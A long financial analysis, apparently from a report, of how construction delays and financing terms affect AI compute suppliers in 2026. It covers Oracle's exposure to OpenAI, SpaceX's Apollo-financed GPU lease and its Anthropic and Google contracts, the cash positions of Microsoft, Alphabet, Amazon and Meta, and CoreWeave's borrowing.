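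Where OpenAI pays only on delivery, a delay postpones its payments. Each gigawatt that Oracle delivers adds about $13 billion a year to OpenAI's bills, so on-time delivery strains its finances more than a delay does. But where OpenAI has prepaid for capacity or bought the chips, a delay means it has spent money on capacity it cannot yet sell. Oracle does not name the customers that have prepaid, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this risk OpenAI has taken on.

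Oracle's accounts show no sign so far that customers are paying late. Unpaid customer bills totaled $11.4 billion at the end of August, or about 54 days of revenue, up from about 50 days in May. A few large bills sent near the end of the quarter could easily explain an increase that small.

In its June annual report, Oracle (2026) warns that if key customers cannot pay, it could be "locked into multi-year commitments" for space it doesn't need. It adds that its leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length or price. For example, if Oracle signed a 15-year lease to serve a five-year contract, it would owe ten years of rent that no customer had yet agreed to cover.

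Oracle could probably find other tenants for now. Its GPUs were 97.9% in use over the summer, and when contracts ran out, customers paid 20% more for the same chips, even though most were at least four years old. But those were ordinary renewals, whereas if OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have to fill whole campuses at once. The other companies big enough to take one are mostly building their own.

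## SpaceX's $40 billion of debt for chips arriving in 2027

SpaceX, best known for its rockets and Starlink satellite internet, also became a large supplier of rented AI chips in 2026. The debt Musk announced that October pays for chips due in the first half of 2027. SpaceX will owe rent on each batch once it arrives, whether or not the building for it is ready.

### How a rocket company came to rent out chips

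SpaceX completed its merger with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. According to Tunguz's analysis of SpaceX's prospectus, Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI business, which includes the social network X, lost about twice its $3.2 billion of revenue. The AI business also spent $12.7 billion on capital expenditure, more than Starlink and the rocket business combined.

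SpaceX trains its Grok models in its Colossus data centers. It began renting some of this capacity to Anthropic in May 2026 and signed up Google in June, though both are competitors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that these cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion in revenue that SpaceX's AI business made in the June quarter.

Unlike most neoclouds, SpaceX can use the chips itself if a customer leaves. That keeps them busy, but training Grok doesn't pay the rent.

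### What Musk had closed in October

On 25 October Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had "closed" $40 billion of debt for GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*, he was answering the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had warned that tight financing and late construction could leave compute idle in 2027. So the main parts of Musk's November warning were already under discussion in October.

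The deal had not yet "closed." SpaceX had signed a binding commitment letter the day before, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Under the letter, an entity managed by the investment firm Apollo would buy the chips and lease them to SpaceX. The entity would do the borrowing, and SpaceX's rent would repay the debt with interest.

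The Financial Times reported in early October that the money would consist of about $10 billion in bank loans and $30 billion in investment-grade debt. Wheatley (2026), in *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up*, adds that the newspaper named Apollo as the lead investor and Pimco, a large bond investor, as another funder. The final structure differed somewhat. On 20 November Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of senior and subordinated notes (subordinated lenders are repaid only after senior ones). Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) names BlackRock, Goldman Sachs's asset management arm and accounts advised by KKR as the anchor investors, and doesn't mention bank loans.

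SpaceX signed the lease itself on 1 December. Second Order by TKN (2026), in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*, compares its terms with those in the October letter:

| | Commitment letter, October | Signed lease, December |
|---|---|---|
| Amount financed | about $40 billion | up to $43.6 billion, for $51.3 billion of equipment |
| Paid before each batch is bought | nothing | 15%, or up to $7.7 billion in total |
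| Repaid each quarter | one-twentieth | one-nineteenth |
| Interest rate | not yet set | about 8.28% |
| Length of each lease | 5 to 5¼ years | about 5 years |

Second Order by TKN concludes that Apollo's entity wanted more of its cash sooner. That is plausible, but SpaceX may also have offered the 15% to get more equipment than the notes would pay for. The interest rate is easier to interpret. SpaceX has an investment-grade rating from all three big agencies, yet it is paying less than one percentage point below the 9% that CoreWeave paid on bonds in the summer of 2025.

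Musk described the debt as mostly callable, meaning that SpaceX can repay it early, and said he expected to do so. But under the signed lease, SpaceX has to pay the outstanding balance plus a "make-whole" amount if it ends the lease early. The make-whole amount normally compensates lenders for interest they will no longer receive, so repaying early may save SpaceX less than "callable" suggests.

### One batch of chips, month by month

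Under the December terms, SpaceX would pay $1.5 billion up front for a $10 billion batch of servers and finance the other $8.5 billion. This example assumes that the servers arrive a month later, installation takes two months, and the first quarterly rent is due three months after delivery. A customer then pays $375 million a month, starting two months after it accepts the capacity. Over a year, that is roughly 30% of the full cost of the site, the same rate as in the earlier estimates. The figures leave out the building, electricity and staff, which SpaceX pays for separately.

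| Month | What happens | SpaceX's cash position if the building is ready | If the building is three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SpaceX pays 15% | −$1.50 billion | −$1.50 billion |
| 1 | Servers arrive and the lease starts | −$1.50 billion | −$1.50 billion |
| 2 | Installation, if the building is ready | −$1.50 billion | −$1.50 billion |
| 3 | Customer accepts, if on time | −$1.50 billion | −$1.50 billion |
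| 4 | First rent, $0.62 billion | −$2.12 billion | −$2.12 billion |
| 5 | First customer payment, if on time | −$1.75 billion | −$2.12 billion |
| 6 | Customer accepts, if late | −$1.37 billion | −$2.12 billion |
| 7 | Second rent, $0.61 billion | −$1.61 billion | −$2.74 billion |
| 8 | First customer payment, if late | −$1.24 billion | −$2.36 billion |
| 9 | Another customer payment | −$0.86 billion | −$1.99 billion |
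| 10 | Third rent, $0.60 billion | −$1.09 billion | −$2.22 billion |

Even if the batch starts on time, SpaceX spends $2.1 billion before the customer pays anything. The three-month delay leaves SpaceX $1.1 billion worse off from month 7 onward, which is the total of the three missing customer payments. If every batch under the lease were delayed as long, SpaceX would be short by about $5.8 billion.

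The delayed receipts are far less than the $51.3 billion of equipment that would stand idle, but they are the right measure of SpaceX's cash need. Apollo's investors have lent most of the money for about five years and cannot demand early repayment if a building is late.

Late chips are a smaller problem for SpaceX than late buildings. If Nvidia delivers a batch three months late, SpaceX loses income but pays little in the meantime, because the rent also starts three months later. If the chips arrive on time but the building has no power, the rent starts anyway. SpaceX has not named the data centers that will receive the chips, so outsiders cannot check whether the buildings will be ready.

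### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

SpaceX described both contracts in filings for its share sale in June. Cape Fear Advisors analyzed those filings in July in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* and worked out how much of the money each customer had actually promised.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 3 May 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Reduced fee while capacity grows | May and June 2026 | until the end of September 2026 |
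| Latest end date | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total if it runs to the end | about $45 billion | about $30 billion |
| Right to cancel | 90 days' notice | 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 |
| Most the customer had to pay when it signed | $3.8 billion | $5.5 billion |

The last row assumes that each customer gives notice as early as it can. Under that assumption, the two customers had firmly committed to about $9 billion of the $75 billion in the headlines, and less after accounting for the reduced fees.

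Musk described the Anthropic contract differently in May, calling it "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". Those terms would have committed Anthropic to paying as much as $11 billion over about nine months. The disagreement has mattered less since the 180 days ran out at the end of October, because under either description each side can now cancel with 90 days' notice.

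Musk also said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". A short term makes sense for a seller that expects prices to rise or wants the chips for its own models, but the same clause lets Anthropic leave if prices fall.

Cape Fear Advisors expected Anthropic to need SpaceX less during 2027 as its supply from elsewhere grew. Anthropic had agreed to take up to two gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027, and another 401 megawatts from the data center company TeraWulf from late 2027. So far, though, Anthropic has ordered more from SpaceX, and once everything is running it is due to pay $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the original fee.

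### The 30 September deadline

SpaceX had to give Google access to about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs by 30 September 2026. If it missed that date and a further month's grace, Google could end the contract or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) also reported the deadline and the grace period when the contract became public. (Its headline is in Singapore dollars.)

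Cape Fear Advisors argued that the chips were not yet running in June. If they had been, it reasoned, SpaceX would have charged the full fee at once instead of giving up as much as $2.76 billion over the summer. That inference is reasonable, though Google may also have needed time to move its work over.

It is not clear whether SpaceX delivered every chip by the deadline, but indirect evidence suggests it did, or came close enough for Google to stay. SpaceX's capacity grew from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June to 1.7 at the end of September. If each GPU uses about two kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, Google's 110,000 GPUs would use around 220 megawatts, which fits within the increase of roughly 300 megawatts.

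Revenue from the AI business also rose from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion in one quarter. Anthropic's full fee accounts for $3.75 billion of the new total, and the business had been earning nearly $1 billion from sources other than the new cloud contracts. That leaves almost $3 billion from Google's reduced fee, further orders, and other sources such as the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had agreed to buy. This is consistent with SpaceX delivering a lot of capacity over the summer, but it doesn't establish how much of that capacity went to Google.

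The lenders' behavior is perhaps better evidence that SpaceX had not lost Google as a customer. Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced the $44 billion of notes three weeks after the grace period ended, and had enlarged the deal because investors wanted more. SpaceX could hardly have hidden the loss of such a big customer from those investors.

If all went to plan, Google has been paying the full $920 million a month since October. Unless a deadline is missed, Google can leave no earlier than about the end of March 2027, when the first Apollo chips should be arriving.

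### How a late start can lose the customer

The month-by-month example assumed that the customer waits. Google's contract shows what can happen if it doesn't have to.

If SpaceX had delivered three weeks late, it would have lost at most about $620 million of Google's October fee. If it had delivered five weeks late, Google could have ended the contract, and SpaceX would have lost the $5.5 billion that Google was otherwise bound to pay. SpaceX's net loss would have depended on how quickly it found another customer. If it had found one at the same price after three months, it would have lost about $2.8 billion.

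Google could also have kept the deal with fewer chips. If SpaceX had only 80,000 of the 110,000 chips ready, the monthly fee would have fallen from $920 million to about $670 million.

Computing capacity was still scarce in late 2026, so SpaceX was in a strong position, as CoreWeave had been a year earlier. If there were spare chips on the market, a supplier could lose the whole contract over a delay of a few weeks.

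Even if nothing is late, customers' ordinary right to cancel can leave SpaceX owing payments without the income to cover them. SpaceX owes rent on the Apollo chips for about five years, but Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice and Google will soon be able to do the same. If SpaceX rents out the new chips on similar terms, it will owe nearly five years of payments with only three months of income guaranteed. Oracle's commitments on its buildings also outlast its customer contracts, but those contracts run for years.

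### The plan for 10 gigawatts in 2027

On its October call with analysts, SpaceX said it was confident it would add 10 gigawatts of compute in 2027, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). By November, SemiAnalysis estimated that the plan was about 13 gigawatts. SpaceX had added 1.1 gigawatts in the year to September 2026.

| SpaceX's finances | |
|---|---|
| Shares sold in June 2026 | $86 billion |
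| Bonds sold days later | $25 billion |
| Cash and marketable securities, end of June | $100 billion |
| Capital expenditure, June quarter | $18.4 billion |
| Revenue, September quarter | $14.6 billion |
| Operating profit, September quarter | $2.8 billion |
| Net income, September quarter | $4.4 billion |
| Capital expenditure forecast, December quarter | $35–40 billion |
| Equipment under the Apollo lease | up to $51.3 billion |

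Fortune (2026) reports the sums raised in June, and ictbusiness.biz reports the cash. SpaceX did much better in the September quarter than in the previous one, when it made an operating loss. But net income was higher than operating profit, so some of that income came from outside the company's ordinary business.

At $50 billion a gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion. The Apollo lease, which its arrangers call the largest GPU financing to date, would equip only about 1.5 gigawatts. SpaceX would need six or seven leases of that size to equip 10 gigawatts, and would also have to pay about $170 billion for buildings, power and cooling. If it spent all of June's $100 billion and borrowed everything available under the lease, it would still be more than $350 billion short.

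SpaceX won't have to pay the whole $500 billion in 2027, because it has already paid for some of the work and landlords or suppliers may pay for part of the rest. But companies normally spend most of the money before a site opens. The spending forecast for the December quarter is equivalent to about $150 billion a year, which is enough for three gigawatts, or four or five with the Apollo chips. For 10 gigawatts to open by the end of 2027, spending would have to rise very steeply early in the year.

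SpaceX's operations don't bring in enough cash to cover this. Peers notes in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that the company used up $16 billion of cash in the June quarter on revenue of $7.8 billion. Capital expenditure was $18.4 billion, so operations must have produced roughly $2.4 billion. At the pace forecast for the December quarter, capital expenditure alone would use up $100 billion in about eight months.

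So SpaceX has to keep borrowing or selling shares, and its bond prices give some idea of how lenders see it. Tunguz found that by August its bonds due in 2031 had slipped to about 98 cents on the dollar, and those due in 2056 to below 91. A general rise in interest rates would also lower the prices of long-dated bonds the most, so not all of the fall necessarily reflects doubts about SpaceX.

The size of the plan also makes delays more expensive. If all 10 gigawatts came online three months late, SpaceX would miss about $37.5 billion in receipts, more than 13 times its operating profit in the September quarter. At its size, SpaceX can absorb the loss from a late batch of chips under the Apollo lease, but probably not the loss from a year in which most of its new sites are late.

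### Building fast

SpaceX deals with the lag between payment and revenue mainly by building very quickly to shorten it. It has used gas turbines instead of a grid connection at Southaven, and it reportedly ran some sites for months without backup power.

Backup power normally means batteries that take over at once and generators that can run for hours or days. A company that opens without waiting for them can start earning sooner. In the example of the $10 billion batch, opening three months earlier brings in an extra $1.1 billion. The company loses about $12 million in fees for each day without power, so it would take about 90 days of outages to cancel out that gain.

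This comparison understates the risk, because a sudden power cut can damage equipment and restarting thousands of linked machines takes time. An AI developer saves its progress regularly during training, so an outage loses only the work since the last save. If the developer is serving paying users, the outage affects all of them. It therefore makes sense for SpaceX to train Grok at an unfinished site, but much less sense to put a customer there who can leave on 90 days' notice.

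Speed also reduces the need for cash only if the chips and the building are ready at the same time. If a fast construction schedule slips to an ordinary one, the chips arrive before the building is ready and the rent starts, as in the late column of the table.

### What Musk gains from the warning

Musk has at least three interests in how people see the AI industry's finances. SpaceX borrows in the same market as the companies he calls fragile, so it benefits if lenders prefer a borrower with rockets and satellites to one with only data centers. It also competes with those companies for customers, who may avoid a supplier they think could fail. If its competitors build less, SpaceX can also charge more for the compute it has. Its right to cancel lets it take that compute back or ask for a new price.

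The November post came one day after Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced the notes. The timing looks convenient, because by then nervous lenders could no longer raise the cost of that deal.

But Musk had said much the same in October, before SpaceX priced the debt, when alarming lenders could still have cost the company money. SpaceX also needs to raise far more than $40 billion to build 10 gigawatts, so Musk has good reason to keep lenders calm as well as reason to give the warning.

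Musk's interests don't make his figures wrong, because the cost of a delay depends on spending, contract terms and construction dates. SpaceX's lease supports part of his argument, since the rent starts on delivery and the customer pays later. The lease also counts against the largest version of it, because five-year funding greatly reduces the cash that a short delay requires.

The loan terms are useful evidence of the risk because lenders lose money if they misjudge it. They offered SpaceX more than it had first asked for, so money was still available for a company with other income. But they charged more than 8% and, by December, SpaceX was paying them 15% of the price of each batch of chips before they bought it. A neocloud without income from satellites or rockets would presumably have to offer lenders more.

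## Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta: paying for the wait from other income

Based on the figures used for SpaceX, a $10 billion batch of servers that starts three months late costs its owner about $1.1 billion in missed customer payments. That is 40% of SpaceX's operating profit for the September quarter of 2026, but only about 2.5% of Microsoft's, which was $45.9 billion according to the company's *FY27 Q1* press release.

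### Why a late site hurts them less

Meta made $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue that quarter from advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Advertisers pay whether or not Meta's newest data center is running. Amazon's shoppers generally pay before Amazon has to pay its suppliers. Microsoft usually bills customers on multi-year contracts a year ahead. At the end of June 2026, it had billed customers $73 billion for services it would deliver over the following year.

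These companies also pay for most of their equipment from general funds, so delayed receipts are the better measure of their need for cash. Musk exempted such companies from his warning about credit in October. Osmonbekov reports that Musk said lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without "substantial revenue independent of AI data centers".

The wait still hurts these companies. Cash spent on an unopened site cannot go to share buybacks or acquisitions, so they borrow sooner than they otherwise would. Their chips also get older during the wait.

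### Microsoft's chips with nowhere to plug them in

Around the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast with Brad Gerstner that the company was no longer short of chips. He said his problem was chips in inventory that he could not plug in. "I don't have warm shells to plug into," he said, meaning powered shells. He did not say how many chips were waiting or what they had cost.

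A few days earlier, Microsoft had told analysts that it was short of capacity. "We know we're behind," said finance chief Amy Hood, as quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2025). A company can have chips in storage and still be short of capacity, because stored chips can't serve customers. Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% in the fiscal year to June 2026.

Microsoft has since opened sites quickly. On its July 2026 call with analysts, it said it had added 88 data centers during the fiscal year and a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter (Microsoft, 2026). It also said it had cut "dock-to-live" time, the time between new GPUs arriving and first being used, by nearly 50% in its largest regions. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, reports a further cut of about 20% for one of Nvidia's newer systems.

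Microsoft gives these improvements only as percentages, but their cash value can be estimated. In the September quarter, it spent about $2.6 billion a week on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, so each week cut from the dock-to-live time frees roughly that much cash.

Demand still exceeded Microsoft's capacity in October 2026. A year earlier, the company had its own chips in storage, but by October 2026 one of its main problems was late delivery of capacity that it rents from other companies. A customer can usually keep its money while it waits for a supplier.

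### Chips that age before they earn

It is much cheaper to finish a building before its chips arrive than to buy chips before the building is ready. If servers last six years, the $33 billion of servers and networking in a one-gigawatt site lose about $460 million of value a month while they sit idle. Microsoft now expects its data centers to last 25 years, so an empty one that cost $17 billion loses only about $57 million a month. The second figure is somewhat too low because cooling and electrical equipment wears out faster than walls do.

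Neither loss appears in profits at first, because companies normally start charging depreciation only when equipment enters service.

Spreading a chip's cost evenly over six years probably understates how much value it loses while idle, since a new chip can usually command a higher price than an old one. Suppose a chip's rent falls by 20% a year and its owner retires it on a fixed date. The first three months would then bring in about 7% of its total rent, compared with 4% if the rent never fell. But rents were not falling in 2026, and Oracle's customers were paying more to renew contracts for old chips. While compute stays that scarce, the owner of an idle chip loses much less from aging than from missed income.

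Microsoft has become more exposed to its equipment aging. Cailian Press reports that short-lived equipment made up half of the company's capital expenditure a year earlier, about two-thirds in the three quarters before the latest one, and about three-quarters now. It interprets the shift as a preference for assets that generate revenue quickly, which is reasonable as long as the buildings are ready.

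Hood told analysts in July that this mix makes Microsoft more flexible. Chips have shorter lead times than buildings, so the company can finish a site before it commits to the most expensive parts, and it can slow its purchases if demand weakens. This protects the company well against a glut but helps less in a shortage, when companies have to order early to get chips at all. Microsoft ended up with uninstalled chips during a shortage.

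### What the accounts show

The table's figures are in billions of dollars, with the year-earlier figure in brackets. Alphabet's come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and Microsoft's and Amazon's come from their annual results.

| Company and period | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | 115.9 (64.6) | 182.9 (136.2) | 67.0 (71.6) |
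| Alphabet, September quarter 2026 | 51.4 (24.0) | 42.3 (48.4) | −9.1 (24.5) |
| Meta, September quarter 2026 | 34.9 (19.4) | 32.8 (30.0) | −2.1 (10.6) |
| Amazon, year to December 2025 | 128.3 (77.7) | 139.5 (115.9) | 11.2 (38.2) |

Microsoft is in the best position. It generated $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the September quarter and expects free cash flow to stay positive for the fiscal year to June 2027. But its cash and short-term investments fell from $94.6 billion to $76.8 billion in the year to June 2026.

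Some of that money went on servers but wasn't counted as capital expenditure. At the end of June, other companies owed Microsoft $27.8 billion in connection with "activities to facilitate the purchase of server components", up from $8.2 billion a year earlier. Microsoft apparently pays for scarce parts before its servers are built, then recovers the money from the manufacturers that build them. The increase of $19.6 billion almost exactly matches an outflow labeled "other" among Microsoft's investments. Free cash flow leaves out this outflow, and including it would reduce Microsoft's figure for the year from $67 billion to about $47 billion.

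Alphabet had its second negative quarter in a row, although operating profit rose by 30%. Most of the fall in its operating cash came from changes in short-term assets and liabilities, which used $17.4 billion after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Inventory alone has grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the end of 2025. Alphabet doesn't explain the increase, but it has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. Much of the inventory could therefore be systems awaiting sale. If so, this is a rare case where money spent on AI chips is working capital in the accounting sense.

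Alphabet's capacity earns money once it is running. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the same quarter (Gerut, 2026).

Amazon started with the least spare operating cash flow. Subtracting the other three companies' forecasts from the four companies' combined spending forecast for 2026 leaves about $220 billion for Amazon. Its operating cash flow would have to grow by 58% in one year to cover that.

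### What assets not yet in service can show

The figures in the table don't show how much equipment is waiting. That equipment would appear under construction in progress, which Alphabet calls "assets not yet in service". In its accounts for June 2025, Microsoft divided its property into land, buildings, computers and furniture, with no separate line for unfinished assets, so an investor reading them that autumn could not have identified the chips Nadella was talking about.

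Even when a company publishes the figure, a rise may mean only that it is building more. Suppose every dollar Alphabet spends takes exactly six months to start earning. The amount not yet earning at any date then equals the last two quarters of capital expenditure. The table compares that case with one in which the wait grew to nine months during the year.

| Money waiting, on Alphabet's actual spending | End of September 2025 | End of September 2026 |
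|---|---|---|
| The wait stays at six months | $46 billion | $96 billion |
| The wait grows from six months to nine | $46 billion | $132 billion |

The amount doubles even with no late sites. The delay adds another $36 billion, but you can't tell from the total alone how much of the rise comes from late sites. Dividing the total by recent monthly spending helps, because that ratio stays at six months in the top row and rises to nine in the bottom row.

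The ratio is also flawed because it depends on what a company buys. Buildings take much longer to construct than chips take to install. If chips rise from half of a company's purchases to three-quarters, as they did at Microsoft, its ratio could fall even as its building delays get longer.

### Meta's shrinking cushion

Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, the first negative quarterly figure since it listed its shares in 2012, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026). Advertising revenue rose by 26%, or about $13 billion, while capital expenditure rose by more than $15 billion. Other costs also grew, so only $2.8 billion of the extra revenue reached operating cash flow.

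AI spending is not the only cause of Meta's negative free cash flow. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, also mentions billions of dollars of settlements. If Meta paid as little as $2.2 billion of them in cash during the quarter, its free cash flow would have been positive without them. At that amount, though, very little would have been left, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier.

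If a delay had cost Meta $5 billion of receipts in each of those quarters, it would still have had $5.6 billion left in 2025 after paying for everything it built. In 2026 it would have been $7.1 billion short and would have had to use savings or borrow.

Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). It had about $44 billion a year earlier, and much of the increase came from $30 billion of bonds that Meta sold in the autumn of 2025 and will have to repay.

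A late site also affects Meta differently from a cloud company, because Meta uses most of its compute itself. It rarely delays customer billing, but it does delay better-targeted advertising and new AI products. Nobody outside Meta can say how much these would have earned in a given month.

### Plans for 2027 and how the companies are raising money

| Company | What it has said about 2027 | Recent fundraising |
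|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | spending will grow in the fiscal year to June 2027 and speed up from January | none in the year to June 2026, when it repaid $3 billion of debt |
| Alphabet | spending will "increase significantly" | $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the September quarter |
| Amazon | it will spend "meaningfully more" | a $15 billion bond sale in November 2025 |
| Meta | it will "continue investing aggressively" | a new class of shares that it could sell later |

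Alphabet raised $41.1 billion in the September quarter to cover a gap of $9.1 billion. The rest is probably for the following quarter. Alphabet has to spend another $63 to $73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan for 2026. If operations bring in the same cash as before, it will be $21 to $31 billion short. It bought back no shares in the September quarter, though it had bought some a year earlier.

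Meta's new shares would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. It has announced no plan to sell any, but it told shareholders in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). That is as much as Musk's figure for the whole industry, but Meta would have years to raise it and would use it mainly to build more.

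In July, Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centers from 15 years to 25, which moves many future leases into a category that it doesn't count as capital expenditure. This lowered its capital expenditure forecast for 2026 to $175 billion without changing what it planned to build. It later cut the forecast to $170 billion because of delays.

### How long Microsoft could wait

Microsoft has given no spending figure for calendar 2027. Suppose it spends $220 billion on its building program, about 30% more than in 2026 and all in cash, and its operations bring in $220 billion, 12% more than the roughly $196 billion of the year to September 2026. The 12% is cautious, because Microsoft's operating cash has recently been growing by about 30% a year. On these assumptions, operations exactly cover the building program, and the cost of any delay has to come out of savings.

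| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | 76.8 |
| Restricted under an agreement with a supplier | −3.8 |
| A year's dividends | −26.4 |
| Debt due within a year | −9.2 |
| Left to cover a delay | 37.4 |

Spending of $220 billion a year is $18.3 billion a month. If working capacity earns 30% of its cost each year, each month that all of it is delayed reduces receipts by $5.5 billion over a full year. Microsoft could therefore cover a delay of just under seven months without borrowing, as long as it stopped buying back shares. If it had to replace all the capital tied up, it could cover only two months.

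The result depends heavily on how fast operating cash from the rest of the business grows. If it grew by 25% instead of 12%, Microsoft would have about $25 billion more and could cover more than eleven months. In practice, it would borrow long before its savings ran out, and its total debt is only about $40 billion.

Alphabet could not do the same, because its operations no longer bring in enough cash to pay for its building program even when sites open on time. A delay would increase a shortfall that it is already covering by borrowing and issuing new shares.

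### Whether their money could meet the need

Under Fitzgerald's forecast for 2027, a three-month delay would cost the four companies about $75 billion of receipts over a full year and tie up an extra $250 billion. Microsoft and Meta alone hold about $159 billion of cash and securities, so the four could easily cover the lost receipts. They could probably raise the $250 billion too, given that Alphabet raised $41 billion in a single quarter, but only if investors kept buying their bonds and shares.

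They can also spend less. Microsoft could stop its share buybacks, which cost $22.3 billion in the year to June, and all four companies could order fewer chips. Long-term commitments limit how much they can cut. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of these commitments, some running past 2031.

These four companies can find the money Musk asked about in fairly ordinary ways, by drawing on savings, selling bonds and new shares, and spending less on buybacks. Investors may demand a higher return, and Meta's shares fell 7% the day after its results. But a delay of a few months is very unlikely to leave any of the four unable to pay its bills.

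The hyperscalers' cash does not automatically reach a neocloud in trouble. A hyperscaler owes a neocloud nothing for capacity that isn't ready, unless it has agreed to pay in advance. It may have good reason to help if it badly needs the site, but it can also wait and take over the building or chips cheaply if the neocloud fails. Hyperscalers also compete with neoclouds for the same lenders when they sell bonds.

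Microsoft's accounts suggest that help goes to companies that can provide scarce parts. Besides the $27.8 billion connected with server components, Microsoft has set aside $11.3 billion in restricted investments under a supplier agreement. A neocloud whose building is late has no working capacity to offer in return for an advance.

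## CoreWeave and smaller AI clouds after lenders pulled back in autumn 2026

A neocloud has no advertising or software income to cover its expenses when a data center opens late, so it has to borrow most of the money that Microsoft could take from savings. In a post on 25 October 2026, Musk predicted that more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge, and wrote that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for any company without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He exempted SpaceX, which has income from Starlink and had arranged its own debt.

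### Whether lenders had really stopped

Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reports that CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in about a month and that yields on some of its bonds topped 16%. The rest of the market fell too. The Next Web put the Nasdaq Composite's drop on 5 November at 5.5%, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Falling share prices make the cash problem worse, because a company then has to sell more shares to raise the same amount.

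A 16% yield on a CoreWeave bond is the return a new buyer would earn at the bond's current price, not the interest rate CoreWeave pays. A bond that pays 9% and has a little over four years left yields 16% if its price falls to about 80 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave still pays 9% on that bond, and would face the 16% rate only if it tried to sell new bonds.

In mid-October, the price of default insurance implied a chance of more than 60% that CoreWeave would default within five years, Osmonbekov reports. On the usual assumption that creditors get back 40 cents on the dollar, a 60% chance implies a premium of about 11% a year, or $1.1 million to insure $10 million of debt. Insuring the same amount of Oracle's debt cost about $295,000 at the time. Eleven points is roughly the gap between the yields on a 16% bond and a US government bond, so the bond and insurance markets priced the risk similarly.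 But 60% is probably too high as a forecast, since sellers of insurance want to be paid for bearing the risk as well as for their expected losses. If creditors got back only 20 cents, the same premium would imply a chance of about 50%.

CoreWeave responded to Musk that the AI cloud market is "not a monolith". A spokesperson told Osmonbekov that lenders distinguish speculative capacity from companies with contracted revenue, creditworthy customers and a record of delivering.

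Completed deals are the best test of who is right, but few of them are useful here. SpaceX's $44 billion of notes, priced on 20 November, shows that investors still had money for AI chips, but it doesn't test Musk's claim because SpaceX is the exception he named. CoreWeave fits his description much better, but it sold about $4.2 billion of convertible bonds and closed a $2.6 billion loan in the third quarter, before he posted.

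*CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes finance chief Nitin Agrawal telling analysts on 10 November, after the post, that "at current yields" the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular assets if the borrower fails. CoreWeave instead planned to borrow within weeks through an investment-grade loan backed by customer contracts. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7 to 7.5%, about half what its ordinary bonds were yielding.

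A loan still under discussion is weaker evidence than a signed one, but it suggests that the market is not almost entirely shut. Musk seems to have been about right on unsecured borrowing and too sweeping on loans backed by good contracts. The dividing line he drew is also slightly off, because CoreWeave has no business like Starlink and its lenders look at who its customers are and whether they have promised to pay.

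That offers little reassurance to the 200 smaller companies, whose customers are often start-ups. Very little is public about their borrowing, and refused loans leave no record.

### How a neocloud borrows

The main instrument is the delayed-draw loan, which CoreWeave was already using when Denton was late. CoreWeave puts the chips and customer contracts into a separate subsidiary, which borrows in stages as CoreWeave buys equipment for particular customers. Customer payments go first to the subsidiary's costs and the loan, and CoreWeave gets what is left.

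In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) set out its borrowing in more detail than most neoclouds do:

| CoreWeave's debt, end of March 2026 | Amount | Effective interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five delayed-draw loans | $11.8 billion | 7% to 15% |
| Equipment makers and a software supplier | $5.0 billion | 10% |
| Ordinary bonds | $3.8 billion | 10% |
| Convertible bonds | $2.6 billion | 2% |
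| Revolving credit line | $1.5 billion | 6% |
| Other | $0.5 billion | 7% to 12% |
| Total | $25.1 billion | |

Buyers of the convertible bonds accept low interest for the chance to get shares. The cost of the delayed-draw loans has fallen from 15% on the first to 7% on the newest, presumably because lenders have seen the earlier ones repaid on schedule and because the customers behind the later ones are more creditworthy.

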